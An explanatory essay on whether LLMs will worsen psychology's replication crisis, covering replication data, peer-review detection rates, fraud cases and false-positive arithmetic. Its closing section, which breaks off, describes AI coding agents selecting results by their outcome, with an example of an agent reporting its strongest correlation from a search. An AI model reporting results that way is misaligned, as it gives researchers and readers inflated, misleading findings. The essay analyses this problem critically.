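# Whether generative AI will worsen the replication crisis in behavioural science

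## The replication crisis and the flaws behind it

The replication crisis is the discovery, over the past fifteen years, that many published findings in psychology and the other behavioural sciences do not appear again when researchers repeat the studies. About half of the retested findings have failed to replicate. The failures include papers that leading journals published after peer review, in which a few specialists assess a manuscript before the journal decides whether to publish it.

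Since late 2022 researchers have also had large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT that learn from text and write prose and code. Some scientists expect them to make the crisis worse. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many flawed findings passed peer review before LLMs existed. A flaw here is a fault in design, data, analysis or reporting serious enough to undermine a paper's main claim.
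2. LLMs make it much cheaper to produce a flawed paper that looks plausible.
3. Reviewers scrutinise each paper no better than before, so their detection rate, the share of flawed papers that they catch, does not rise.
4. A larger share of published findings is therefore flawed.
5. Fewer published findings therefore replicate.

Comerford (2025), a professor of economics and behavioural science at the University of Stirling, makes most of this argument in *We risk a deluge of AI-written ‘science’ pushing corporate interests*. His main worry is research that firms commission to persuade, as when the drug company Wyeth paid for ghostwritten journal articles that played down the harms of its hormone replacement drugs. He writes that a paper used to take months, but one person with AI tools can now produce several valid-looking ones in hours. His figures come from public health, not behavioural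 science. Studies linking a single factor to a single health outcome averaged four a year between 2014 and 2021, but 190 appeared in the first ten months of 2024. Such studies draw on datasets with thousands of people and hundreds of variables, where some correlations will arise by chance. Comerford thinks peer review is "ill-equipped to cope" because journals do not reward reviewers for the time it takes to check plans, data and code.

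He does not mention replication, so the last step is an inference from his article. An earlier step also has a gap, because his figures show an increase in papers, while the argument requires an increase in the *share* that are flawed. Suppose journals receive 50 flawed and 50 sound papers, and reviewers stop 30% of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones. Journals then publish 35 flawed papers and 50 sound ones, so 41% of what they publish is flawed. That share rises to 58% if LLMs double only the flawed submissions, but stays at 41% if they double both kinds. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument does depend on LLMs helping bad research more than good research, or on reviewers catching a smaller share of flawed papers as submissions increase.

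### How the crisis came to light

Two events in 2011 shook confidence in psychology research. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the field's most respected journals, published nine experiments in which Daryl Bem reported evidence that people can sense future events. Bem had used the field's ordinary methods, so readers had to accept precognition or doubt the methods. Later that year, Tilburg University announced that Diederik Stapel, a prominent social psychologist there, had invented data.

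In the same autumn, *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that researchers can reach a false finding without inventing data. Behavioural scientists usually judge a result by its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. They call the result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When there is no real effect, a significant result is a false positive, and the threshold is supposed to limit these to one test in twenty.

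Simmons and his co-authors had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and then give their birth dates. After the researchers adjusted for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group was younger, at 20.1 years against 21.5 (p = 0.040). This result had to be false, because a song cannot change a person's age. The participants were real and the statistical test was legitimate, but the false result came from choices the researchers made and did not disclose.

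That demonstration did not show how often such things happened. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published the first large-scale estimate in 2015 after repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. While 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were on average about half as large.

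### What the SCORE programme found

The broadest evidence, from April 2026, comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the programme involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from psychology and economics to education and criminology. Different teams then tested three properties on subsets of these papers. Reproducibility is whether the same data and analysis give the published numbers. Robustness is whether the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. Replicability is whether the finding appears again when researchers repeat the study with new data.

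In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) searched for the data behind 600 papers, writing to the authors when nothing was online. They obtained the authors' data for 24%. Analysts could test 143 papers, some only by rebuilding the dataset from public sources, which left most of the 600 untested. According to the Center for Open Science's summary, 54% of the tested papers reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately, meaning that effects came within 15% of the published ones and p-values within 0.05. Analysts precisely reproduced 77% of papers when they had both data and code, but only 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset. Mismatches in rebuilt datasets may be due to the analysts rather than the authors.

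In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) gave one claim from each of 100 papers, with the original data, to at least five independent analysts. The 457 analysts chose their own methods and produced 504 reanalyses. Of these, 74% led to the original conclusion, 24% to no effect or an unclear result, and 2% to the opposite effect. Effect sizes agreed far less, with only 34% of reanalyses coming within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst reached the published conclusion. This was true of nearly half of the claims from experiments but less than a third of those from observational studies, where analysts have more to decide. The sample probably makes the literature look more robust than it is, because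 Aczel and colleagues left out papers whose data they could not get or whose published numbers they could not reproduce. On the other hand, the results may understate robustness if some reanalysts wanted to find a different answer.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 claims from 164 papers, all of them positive results. They collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original studies had not used. They used the original materials where they could, sent their designs to peer review in advance, and preregistered them, which means recording the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the data. Their studies were large enough that the median replication had 99.6% statistical power, meaning a 99.6% chance of detecting a real effect of the size that the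 original paper had reported.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) gave a significant result with the original pattern when replicated. Some papers supplied several claims, and the rate is 49.3% when each paper counts once. Replications found no significant effect for 40.4% of papers and a significant effect with a different pattern for 9.7%. The replication rate was 49.0% in psychology, lowest in economics at 42.5% and highest in education at 63.1%, though education had only 13 papers and differences of this size could easily be chance.

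The effects were also smaller in the replications. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they are perfectly related. A correlation of 0.25 means that one thing accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, while 0.10 means it accounts for 1%.

SCORE's replicators completed work on 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, with a bias towards studies that were feasible to replicate. Nobody knows whether cheaper studies replicate better or worse than expensive ones. All of the original papers predate LLMs, so SCORE's figures are a baseline and cannot show whether LLMs have changed anything.

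### How to count a successful replication

The 49.3% figure comes from one way of counting successful replications. Tyner and colleagues used 13, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from counting a replication as successful only if the original effect lay inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with its data. By that rule, a real but smaller effect can count as a failure, especially in a large replication, where the interval is narrow. The highest rate came from a meta-analysis, which combined each original result with its replication and tested whether the pooled effect was significant. Because every original result was positive, including it makes success more likely.

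Daniël Lakens, a Dutch methodologist, thinks the choice is less open than this spread suggests. In *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), he argues that the original researchers made their claim by rejecting "no effect" at a fixed error rate, so a replicator should ask whether the same test on new data permits the same claim. If the original researchers also claimed a particular effect size, the replicator should compare effect sizes too. In his view, the other eleven measures address different questions, and taking the median of all thirteen doesn't answer any of these questions.

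Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, are more pessimistic about single cases. They found that, at the sample sizes typical of SCORE, none of the measures can reliably show whether one original study and one replication agree. They then estimated the effect behind each pair with several methods, some of which correct for the original result having been significant. The estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. Yet the methods rejected "no effect" in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, more often than the replications alone had succeeded.

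Those results are compatible if many of the failed replications tested effects that are real but small. The replications' 99.6% power was for detecting the original effect size, but a study with 545 participants, the median for the replications, has only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. So a replication can be large by the standards of its field and still miss a real effect of that size about one time in three.

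Researchers also disagree about whether a replication rate of about half is low. Rubin (2026), in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, points out that nobody has established what the rate should be. A field that tests bold ideas ought to see more failures than one that tests safe ones. The rate can, however, be compared with expectations. In earlier projects, people forecast that about 63% of findings would replicate, and about 50% did. Rubin doubts that a gap of 13 points makes a crisis. Tyner and colleagues partly agree, and think the problem is more overconfidence about published claims than the rate itself. This does little to weaken the argument that LLMs will lower the rate, because any of the better measures would show a fall, provided that later projects counted in the same way.

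### The kinds of flaw, and which of them a reader can see

Reviewers normally work from the manuscript, so it matters which flaws are visible in it. Low power is the easiest to see, because a paper states its sample size. The original papers in the SCORE replications had a median sample of about 206. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has roughly a 30% chance of detecting it. With 206 participants, no correlation below about 0.14 reaches significance, so a researcher studying a true correlation of 0.10 gets a significant result only when chance has inflated the estimate. That alone would make effects shrink on replication, even without misconduct. A reviewer can make this calculation, but only after guessing the size of the true effect.

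P-hacking is much harder to see. Researchers can nearly always analyse their data in several defensible ways. Trying several before choosing which to report is called specification search, and it becomes p-hacking when they choose an analysis because its result is significant. Simmons and colleagues looked at how researchers in roughly 30 *Psychological Science* articles excluded reaction times that were too slow. Some removed the slowest 2.5%, others the slowest 10%, and others everything above a fixed limit, which ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a reviewer who sees one in a manuscript has no reason to object. Researchers can also p-hack without being dishonest, because people easily persuade themselves that the rule that gave the result they hoped for was the sensible one.

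P-hacking sometimes leaves a trace: p-values just under the threshold. The Beatles experiment had 0.040, and a companion study, in which a children's song made students feel older, had 0.033. One such value means little, but a paper with four of them and nothing smaller deserves suspicion. In 2011, Simmons and his co-authors proposed having authors disclose their choices as a remedy. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they put the most weight on preregistration, which gives readers a dated plan to compare with the finished paper.

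Without such a plan, a reader also cannot tell whether researchers came up with their hypothesis after seeing the results, which psychologists call HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known". Suppose a researcher surveys students on twenty attitudes, finds that one differs between first-born and later-born children, and writes an introduction that predicts exactly that difference. The data that suggested the idea now appear to confirm it. The resulting paper is hard to distinguish from a report of a successful prediction, and it may well read better than an honest account of the search.

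Coding errors, such as a reversed scale or a mislabelled column, are in files that most readers never open. Occasionally one shows in the paper itself, for example when the sample size in a table disagrees with the one in the methods section. Otherwise a reader needs the paper's data and code, and Miske and colleagues could obtain both for only 20% of their 600 papers. Even then, rerunning the code may repeat the mistake. As they stress, a finding can reproduce exactly and still be wrong, because the data contain errors, the design is confounded (something other than the supposed cause differs between the groups), or the authors reported only one of many analyses.

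Fabrication can be even harder to detect. *RobustiPy*, a paper on software that runs many alternative analyses of one dataset, examines an influential study of how networking affects people's sense of moral impurity. The journal retracted the study after Data Colada, the blog of Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, presented evidence that someone had altered the data. Alternative analyses of the published dataset still appeared to support the study's hypothesis, so running more analyses does not help when the data are false. A replication can expose a claim based on false data, and Lakens's textbook chapter *Replication Studies* lists this as one purpose of direct replication.

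### The arithmetic of false positives

With an error rate of 5%, far more than 5% of the findings in a literature can still be false, as two short calculations show.

The first concerns one researcher running several tests. If there is no real effect, each test has a 95% chance of correctly coming out non-significant. The chance that five independent tests all do so is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one significant result. A researcher who runs five tests and reports only the one that "worked" has a false-positive rate of nearly one in four, although the rate stated in the paper will be one in twenty.

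Real alternatives are rarely independent, because they reuse the same data. Simmons and colleagues therefore simulated 15,000 experiments with no effect in them for each of several common practices:

| What the researcher may do | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Choose between two related outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
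| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two or all three | 12.6% |
| The first three practices together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each practice looks harmless alone. In combination they make a false positive more likely than not.

The second calculation concerns a whole field. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 25 are true, with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate. They detect half of the true ones, which gives 12.5 correct significant results. Of the 75 false hypotheses, 5% come out significant by chance, which gives another 3.75. So 3.75 of the 16.25 significant results, or 23%, are false, even though no researcher did anything wrong. (The match with the earlier 23% is a coincidence.)

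The share of significant results that are false depends on the inputs. With 20% power and everything else the same, it is 43%. P-hacking raises it more. If every researcher used the first three practices in the table, the 75 false hypotheses would produce about 23 false positives instead of four. The same practices would also make more of the true effects significant, but there are only 25 of those, so between 48% and 65% of the significant results would be false.

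### Was the crisis a failure to spot flaws?

The argument about LLMs starts from the claim that flawed findings got past reviewers. SCORE's results alone do not establish this, because a finding can fail to replicate even when there was no flaw to spot.

This can happen when researchers test few true hypotheses. In the example above, honest researchers with 25 true hypotheses in 100 would see about 77% of their significant results confirmed by an ideal replication. With only nine true hypotheses in 100, the figure drops to about half, close to what Tyner and colleagues observed. Every paper in that literature could be faultless, leaving reviewers no grounds for rejecting those with false findings. However, nobody knows the real proportion of true hypotheses, so the explanation is hard to test. It also fits poorly with the estimates of van Aert and colleagues, who found evidence of some effect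 in most pairs of studies. Such evidence should be less common if most failed replications were due to false positives in the original studies.

Replications may also fail because effects are real but vary between populations and settings. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A replicator today must decide whether to use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the effect may not appear if they choose wrongly. Hoffmann and colleagues point to projects in which effects varied noticeably even though the researchers had carefully controlled the materials and procedures. Variation surely explains some failures. But variation alone should make replication effects larger than the originals about as often as smaller, and in SCORE they were smaller for 80% of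 papers, so something also pushed the original estimates upward.

Selection by journals is the obvious candidate for a cause. In 200 of SCORE's papers, coders extracted every main claim whether or not it was significant, and 89.6% of the claims were significant. Honest testing could hardly produce that figure. Studies with 50% power would give significant results half the time even if every hypothesis were true, and 16% of the time in the example with 25 true hypotheses in 100. The missing nonsignificant results must have either gone unpublished or become significant after further analysis. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) observes that when journals publish only significant results, significance no longer separates true findings from false ones. It also warns against reading the 2011 simulations as a measurement of the actual false positive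 rate. They established that the risk of false positives was high, which many later writers took to mean that the actual rate was high.

Selection and p-hacking are hard to separate, because a preference for significant results gives researchers a reason to p-hack. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, model the two together. They distinguish fast p-hacking, in which a researcher discards a failed experiment and runs it again, from slow p-hacking, in which small changes to the analysis push a result over the significance threshold. Fast p-hacking always adds to the exaggeration that selection causes. Slow p-hacking can reduce it when journals reject nearly everything that is not significant. Published estimates that were not p-hacked then tend to lie well above the threshold, while slowly p-hacked ones lie right at it and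 bring the average closer to the true effect. In data on behavioural nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, they estimate that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54% of the bias. In data on development aid and economic growth, it added 27%. They call the evidence suggestive, and it concerns only the average size of published effects. A literature could have less exaggerated averages and still contain more false positives.

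SCORE's results do not show how much each of these causes contributed to the failures. Tyner and colleagues did not examine which features of a paper were associated with failure, and the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. The robustness results suggest that choices of analysis explain some of the failures, since about a quarter of reanalyses did not reach the published conclusion from the same data. But a reviewer who saw only the reported analysis would have had no sign of this, or of unpublished failed experiments, or of how unlikely the hypothesis was to begin with.

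The premise therefore holds in a weaker form than the one usually stated. Reviewers passed many findings that later failed to replicate, but in an unknown and probably large share of cases the manuscript did not contain the evidence against the finding. LLMs could therefore lower replicability even if careful reviewers had no reason to reject any of the resulting papers, because they could let researchers test more hypotheses and try more analyses for each result they report.

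## What peer review caught before language models

An editor who thinks a submission has promise sends it to two or three specialists, who normally work unpaid. Each receives the manuscript, often with supplementary tables and materials, and sometimes with links to the data, the code and the preregistration. The reviewers write reports and recommend that the journal accept the paper, reject it or ask for revisions, and the editor decides. In a 2018 survey by Publons, a company that kept records of reviewers' work, the median time spent on a review was five hours.

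In five hours a reviewer can read a paper closely and judge its argument, but can seldom rerun the analysis. According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a 2008 commentary on epidemiology, reviewers rarely have the data and code, and would not realistically have time to check them if they did. More psychologists share their files now, but checking them is still slow. In *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026), a post on his blog The 20% Statistician, Lakens describes basic mistakes that stop shared code from running, such as missing files, renamed files, and code that looks for data in a folder on the author's own computer. The checker then has to write to the authors and wait, often several times. Even when the code runs, someone has to compare its output with every number in the manuscript.

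A preregistration is much shorter than a dataset, but reviewers often don't read it either, at least in medicine, where researchers must register clinical trials publicly in advance. In a survey published by Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud in 2013, only about a third of reviewers had looked at the register entry for the trial they were reviewing.

### Errors planted on purpose

Editors cannot normally work out what share of a submission's flaws reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many it contains. Three research teams at medical journals solved this problem by inserting the flaws themselves.

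Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, invented a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They wrote it up with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found, on average, about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on two of the eight on average. Reviewers did not find more weaknesses when the authors' names were hidden from them or when they had to sign their reports.

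The largest trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over the study period. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the later two. Training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of health research, has since reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

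In all three trials, then, a reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the major errors on average. Reviewers stop a larger share of flawed papers, because one fatal error is enough to reject a paper and a reviewer who has found one has little reason to list the rest. In the Baxt trial, 117 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation wanted to reject the manuscript, but it contained ten major errors, and few real submissions can have that many. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of finding the only major error in a paper, two reviewers working independently would catch it 51% of the time and three would catch it 66% of the time, provided that the editor acted on every warning.

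Reviewers are not fully independent, because some errors are harder than others for everyone to spot. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients to groups could favour one treatment. But fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the paper noticed it. Reviewers were especially poor at spotting errors about the study's context, and adding a third reviewer does little to catch these.

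These were also errors that a careful reader could find in the text. A reviewer is much less likely to catch p-hacking or a mislabelled column, so for behavioural science the trials are better read as showing how reviewers handle visible flaws. It is hard to say whether psychologists would do better or worse than doctors on the same task, though medical reviewers have long had standard checklists for clinical trials, which ought to help them.

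Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 reviewers for a psychology journal manuscripts with the same introduction and methods but different results. He had accidentally left an inconsistency in the manuscript. Among reviewers whose version supported the theory that the journal's readers tended to hold, 25% noticed it, compared with 71% of those whose version contradicted the theory. The groups had only about fifteen reviewers each, so the exact figures mean little, but a larger trial in orthopaedics found the same pattern. Emerson and colleagues (2010) planted five errors in two versions of one paper. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors when the paper reported no difference between treatments and 0.41 when it reported a positive result. Nearly 90% of the main claims that SCORE's coders extracted were statistically significant, so reviewers in behavioural science mostly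 read the kind of paper they check least carefully.

### How far reviewers agree

If reviewers reliably recognised flawed papers, two reviewers of the same manuscript would usually make the same recommendation. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of reviewer agreement covering more than 19,000 manuscripts. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers each reject half of the manuscripts they read, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

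Some of this disagreement is useful. Editors often pick one reviewer who knows the statistics and another who knows the theory, and two reviewers who look for different flaws will find more than two who look for the same ones. But low agreement also means that a paper's acceptance depends heavily on who reviews it, and that sound papers get rejected along with flawed ones.

Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve psychology articles by researchers at prestigious departments, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious methodological flaws. Peters and Ceci suspected bias against unknown institutions. Chance could also explain the result, because these journals rejected about 80%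 of submissions, so random selection would have rejected about seven of the nine. Under either explanation, reviewers objected to the methods of papers that the same journals had already accepted.

### An audit of *Psychological Science*

More recent evidence comes from checking papers after they passed review. The Institute for Replication, which organises teams of researchers to rerun published analyses, examined articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report that 67 teams used a common protocol to cover 64 articles, 44% of those eligible.

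Teams that started from the authors' final dataset, the cleaned file used for the reported tests, fully reproduced the results in 58.2% of cases and partly in another 32.8%. They fully reproduced the results from the raw data in only 28.4% of cases and failed altogether in 37.3%. Many of those failures must come from missing files, since authors had fully shared the raw data for only 46.3% of articles and the cleaning scripts for the same proportion. Such a failure does not mean that the paper is wrong, but it leaves nobody outside the research team able to check how the authors excluded participants, built their variables and arrived at their final sample, the choices that offer the most room for p-hacking.

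The teams found coding errors in 43.3% of articles and problems of statistical reporting or documentation in 32.8%. About 63% had at least one of the two. Most of the problems were minor, but in 40.5% of the articles with problems, or about a quarter of all the articles examined, at least one could have changed an estimate, a standard error, a p-value or the interpretation. Such a change would not always undermine an article's main claim, so the share of articles with a serious coding or reporting flaw is probably below a quarter.

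The preregistrations are better evidence of what reviewers check, because comparing a plan with a manuscript requires no coding. Of 50 preregistered articles, 42 departed from the plan in some way, and 17 of those 42 disclosed none of their departures. Reviewers could in principle have noticed every departure. Many departures are harmless, and some improve the research, but readers of a preregistered study will assume that the analysis followed the plan unless told otherwise. The plans were also often vague on important points. More than 90% named the hypotheses, the main outcome and the statistical model, but fewer than half described how to clean the data, and fewer than 10% described how to correct for testing several hypotheses.

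Because these articles appeared in 2024 and 2025, some of their authors may already have used LLMs to write code or text, but an earlier audit suggests that the problems are older. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (*Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, 2021) checked 25 articles published in the same journal in 2014 and 2015, all with shared data. At first, 16 of the 25 had at least one major numerical discrepancy, and the auditors could reproduce only nine without the authors' help. The discrepancies did not appear to affect the original conclusions. The two audits used different rules, so the difference between their percentages is not evidence of a trend.

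Neither audit shows what share of errors reviewers caught, because auditors see only the errors that got through and have no record of those that authors fixed before publication. The audits do show that a leading journal, while it was encouraging authors to share data, regularly published papers with errors that a person with the files could find.

### Who uncovers fabrication

Reviewers are even less likely to catch invented data, because a competent fabricator's manuscript has nothing visibly wrong with it. In the best-known cases, the people who exposed the fabrication had information the reviewers had never seen.

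Three young researchers in Diederik Stapel's own department at Tilburg exposed him by gathering evidence for months and taking it to the head of department in 2011. Stapel had often given his students and co-authors finished datasets that he said he had collected himself, so even they had not seen the raw data. The committees that investigated him reported in 2012, in *Flawed Science*, that they had established fraud in 55 publications. They also criticised editors and reviewers for missing results that were too good to be true and for sometimes favouring a neat story over a full account of the experiments.

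Since then, outsiders with data files have found most of the cases. In 2023 Data Colada published evidence of fraud in four articles co-authored by Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor who has denied wrongdoing. The journals retracted all four, and Harvard dismissed her after its own investigation. In *Data Falsificada #5*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2026) describe evidence of fraud in another article, from 2011. They could examine it because its first author, Adam Grant, sent them data files.

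The paper that *Psychological Science* retracted in September 2026 is the most instructive, because its peer reviews survive. Dan Ariely, of Duke University, and Klaus Wertenbroch, of the business school INSEAD, published it in 2002. They reported that people do better work when someone else sets them evenly spaced deadlines than when they choose their own. The first of the paper's two main studies had 99 participants, all executives taking a course at MIT. One section had fixed deadlines for three short papers, and students in the other section chose their own.

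Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, tried to work out how the spreadsheet's final grades had been calculated from the five component grades. In the section with fixed deadlines, the final grade was a simple average, with everyone given full marks for participation. In the other section, the same rule gave exactly the recorded grade for 36 of 49 students. The other 13 grades differed by whole numbers, such as minus 20 or plus 10, and 12 of these differences favoured the hypothesis that students who spread out their deadlines do better. When they recalculated the grades, that result disappeared.

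The bloggers dated the change using a working paper from 2001. The average grades in the two versions were identical, but the test comparing the sections gave t = 2.92 in the working paper and t = 3.03 in the published one. The recalculated grades reproduce the earlier number and the spreadsheet's grades reproduce the later one, so someone altered the grades after the authors had submitted the paper. Wertenbroch, who according to the bloggers never had access to the data, still had the journal's letters from 2001. In one, a reviewer asked the authors to show that students who chose evenly spaced deadlines did about as well as students who had them imposed. This was a good request, because the analysis would separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the two sections. The answer came from the altered grades, and the reviewer had no way to tell it from a real one.

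In the second study, 60 participants proofread three documents over 21 days. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn and colleagues found several anomalies in this study, including duplicated values and an effect that was implausibly large for 20 people per group. A sceptical reviewer could have noticed the size of the effect in 2002, but the duplicated values were only in the data file.

Data Colada had that file by luck, because Kyle Hyndman, then a doctoral student, had asked for the data in 2006 and kept them. He and Alberto Bisin sent the files to Data Colada in August 2023, a week after Gino had sued its three bloggers for $25 million. The lawsuit, which a court later dismissed, left the bloggers too busy to do more than a quick analysis. They returned to the data three years later, when they learned that Hyndman and Bisin's *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*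 (2026) was about to appear. In the replication, changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. Simine Vazire, the journal's editor-in-chief, said in Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) that the replication alone was not a basis for considering retraction or an investigation. Wertenbroch asked for the retraction three days after he saw the analysis of the data. Ariely wrote in *An Update* (2026) that neither his records nor his memory were sufficient to answer the questions about the data.

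The failed replication showed that the finding was doubtful, and the spreadsheet showed why, but this took 24 years. We can't tell from these cases how often reviewers stop fabricated papers, because a reviewer who distrusts a manuscript and recommends rejection leaves no public record. But in each case where the fabrication became known, peer review had let the paper through, and exposing it depended on a few unusually persistent people who had a copy of the data.

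### The share of published papers that are flawed

A detection rate does not by itself give the share of published papers that are flawed. That share also depends on how many flawed papers journals receive and how many sound ones they turn away. Let *q* be the flawed share of submissions, *d* the detection rate, and *r* the share of sound papers that journals reject. The journal publishes the flawed papers that reviewers miss, *q*(1 − *d*), and the sound papers that they do not reject, (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). The flawed share of what it publishes is therefore

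F = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − r)]

Suppose that half of all submissions are flawed, and that reviewers catch 60% of those but also reject 40% of the sound ones. Of 100 submissions, the journal publishes 20 flawed papers and 30 sound ones, so F is 40%. These inputs are illustrative, and the values of *q* and *r* are guesses. Two or three reviewers might catch a single visible error about 60% of the time if each has a 30% chance of spotting it, as assumed earlier, but that rate is surely too high for flaws that do not show in the manuscript.

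The formula also leaves out revision, in which reviewers get authors to repair a flaw, even though a repaired paper counts as a success for review.

Authors usually send rejected papers to other journals. Suppose each paper can go to up to three journals in all, with the same odds at each. The chance that all three reject a flawed paper is 0.6³, or about 22%, so 78% of flawed papers are published. For a sound paper the chance is 0.4³, or about 6%, so 94% are published. F rises to 46%. With enough journals it would approach 50%, the share of flawed papers among submissions, and review would filter out almost nothing.

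| Flawed share of submissions (q) | Detection rate (d) | Sound papers rejected (r) | Flawed share of published papers (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| 0.5, up to three journals | 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20% |

The lower rows describe possible effects of LLMs. If LLMs raise the flawed share of submissions to 60% and tired reviewers catch only half of the flawed papers, more than half of what journals publish is flawed. If reviewers instead catch 90% through better checking, perhaps with AI reviewers, F drops to 20%, well below the original 40%. To keep F at 40% when *q* rises to 0.6, reviewers would have to catch about 73% of flawed papers instead of 60%.

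The formula is easier to reason about as odds. The odds that a published paper is flawed equal the odds that a submitted paper is flawed, *q*/(1 − *q*), multiplied by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *r*). Review affects only the second factor, which depends on how much more often reviewers reject flawed papers than sound ones. If a journal rejected papers at random, *d* would equal *r*, and the share of flawed papers would be the same among its published papers as among its submissions, however few it accepted.

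This is why a low acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality. The journal in the example rejects half of its submissions. A prestigious journal that rejects 90% of flawed papers and 85% of sound ones turns away 87.5% of what it receives, but 40% of what it publishes is still flawed. Fourie (2026) points out in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* that acceptance rates at the top five economics journals fell from about 15% to about 6% between 1990 and 2012. That fall does not imply that their reviewers became better at recognising flaws.

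Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, uses the same three ingredients in his model but assumes that experts judge perfectly every paper they have time to read. The planted-error trials make that assumption hard to accept for real reviewers. His conclusion that rejecting sound papers makes publication less informative still applies, though, because readers can learn from publication only to the extent that published papers differ from unpublished ones. In the example, 40% of the published papers are flawed, compared with 60% of the rejected ones. A reader who knew nothing about a paper would put the chance of a flaw at 50%, so learning that it passed review lowers the estimate by ten points.

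The formula does not include the total number of submissions, so an increase in submissions alone raises the number of flawed papers but not their share. Readers would still meet more false leads, and replicators would have more papers to retest. But LLMs can change *q* directly by affecting the analyses behind the papers.

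## AI agents that analyse data

A coding agent is an LLM that can run its own code. The model writes a command, a program executes it and adds the output to the model's input, and this repeats until the model writes a final answer. Given a dataset and a question, the agent can clean the data, fit statistical models and draft the results. Lyttelton and colleagues surveyed social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 20% of the quantitative researchers and 39% of the economists used coding agents regularly.

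Like any analyst, an agent has to choose which result to report. If it bases that choice on how the results come out, it is p-hacking, even if nobody asked it to, and it adds to the flawed papers that journals receive.

### Where selection enters

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, behavioural data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. A few minutes later, the agent replied that it had run all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons. The strongest finding was that people with more education did fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). The question was innocent and the agent disclosed its search, but that p-value is only correct for a test chosen before looking at the data. For example, ten variables give 45 pairwise correlations. If all 45 were independent and none reflected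 a real relationship, there would still be a 58% chance that the strongest had a p-value of 0.019 or lower.

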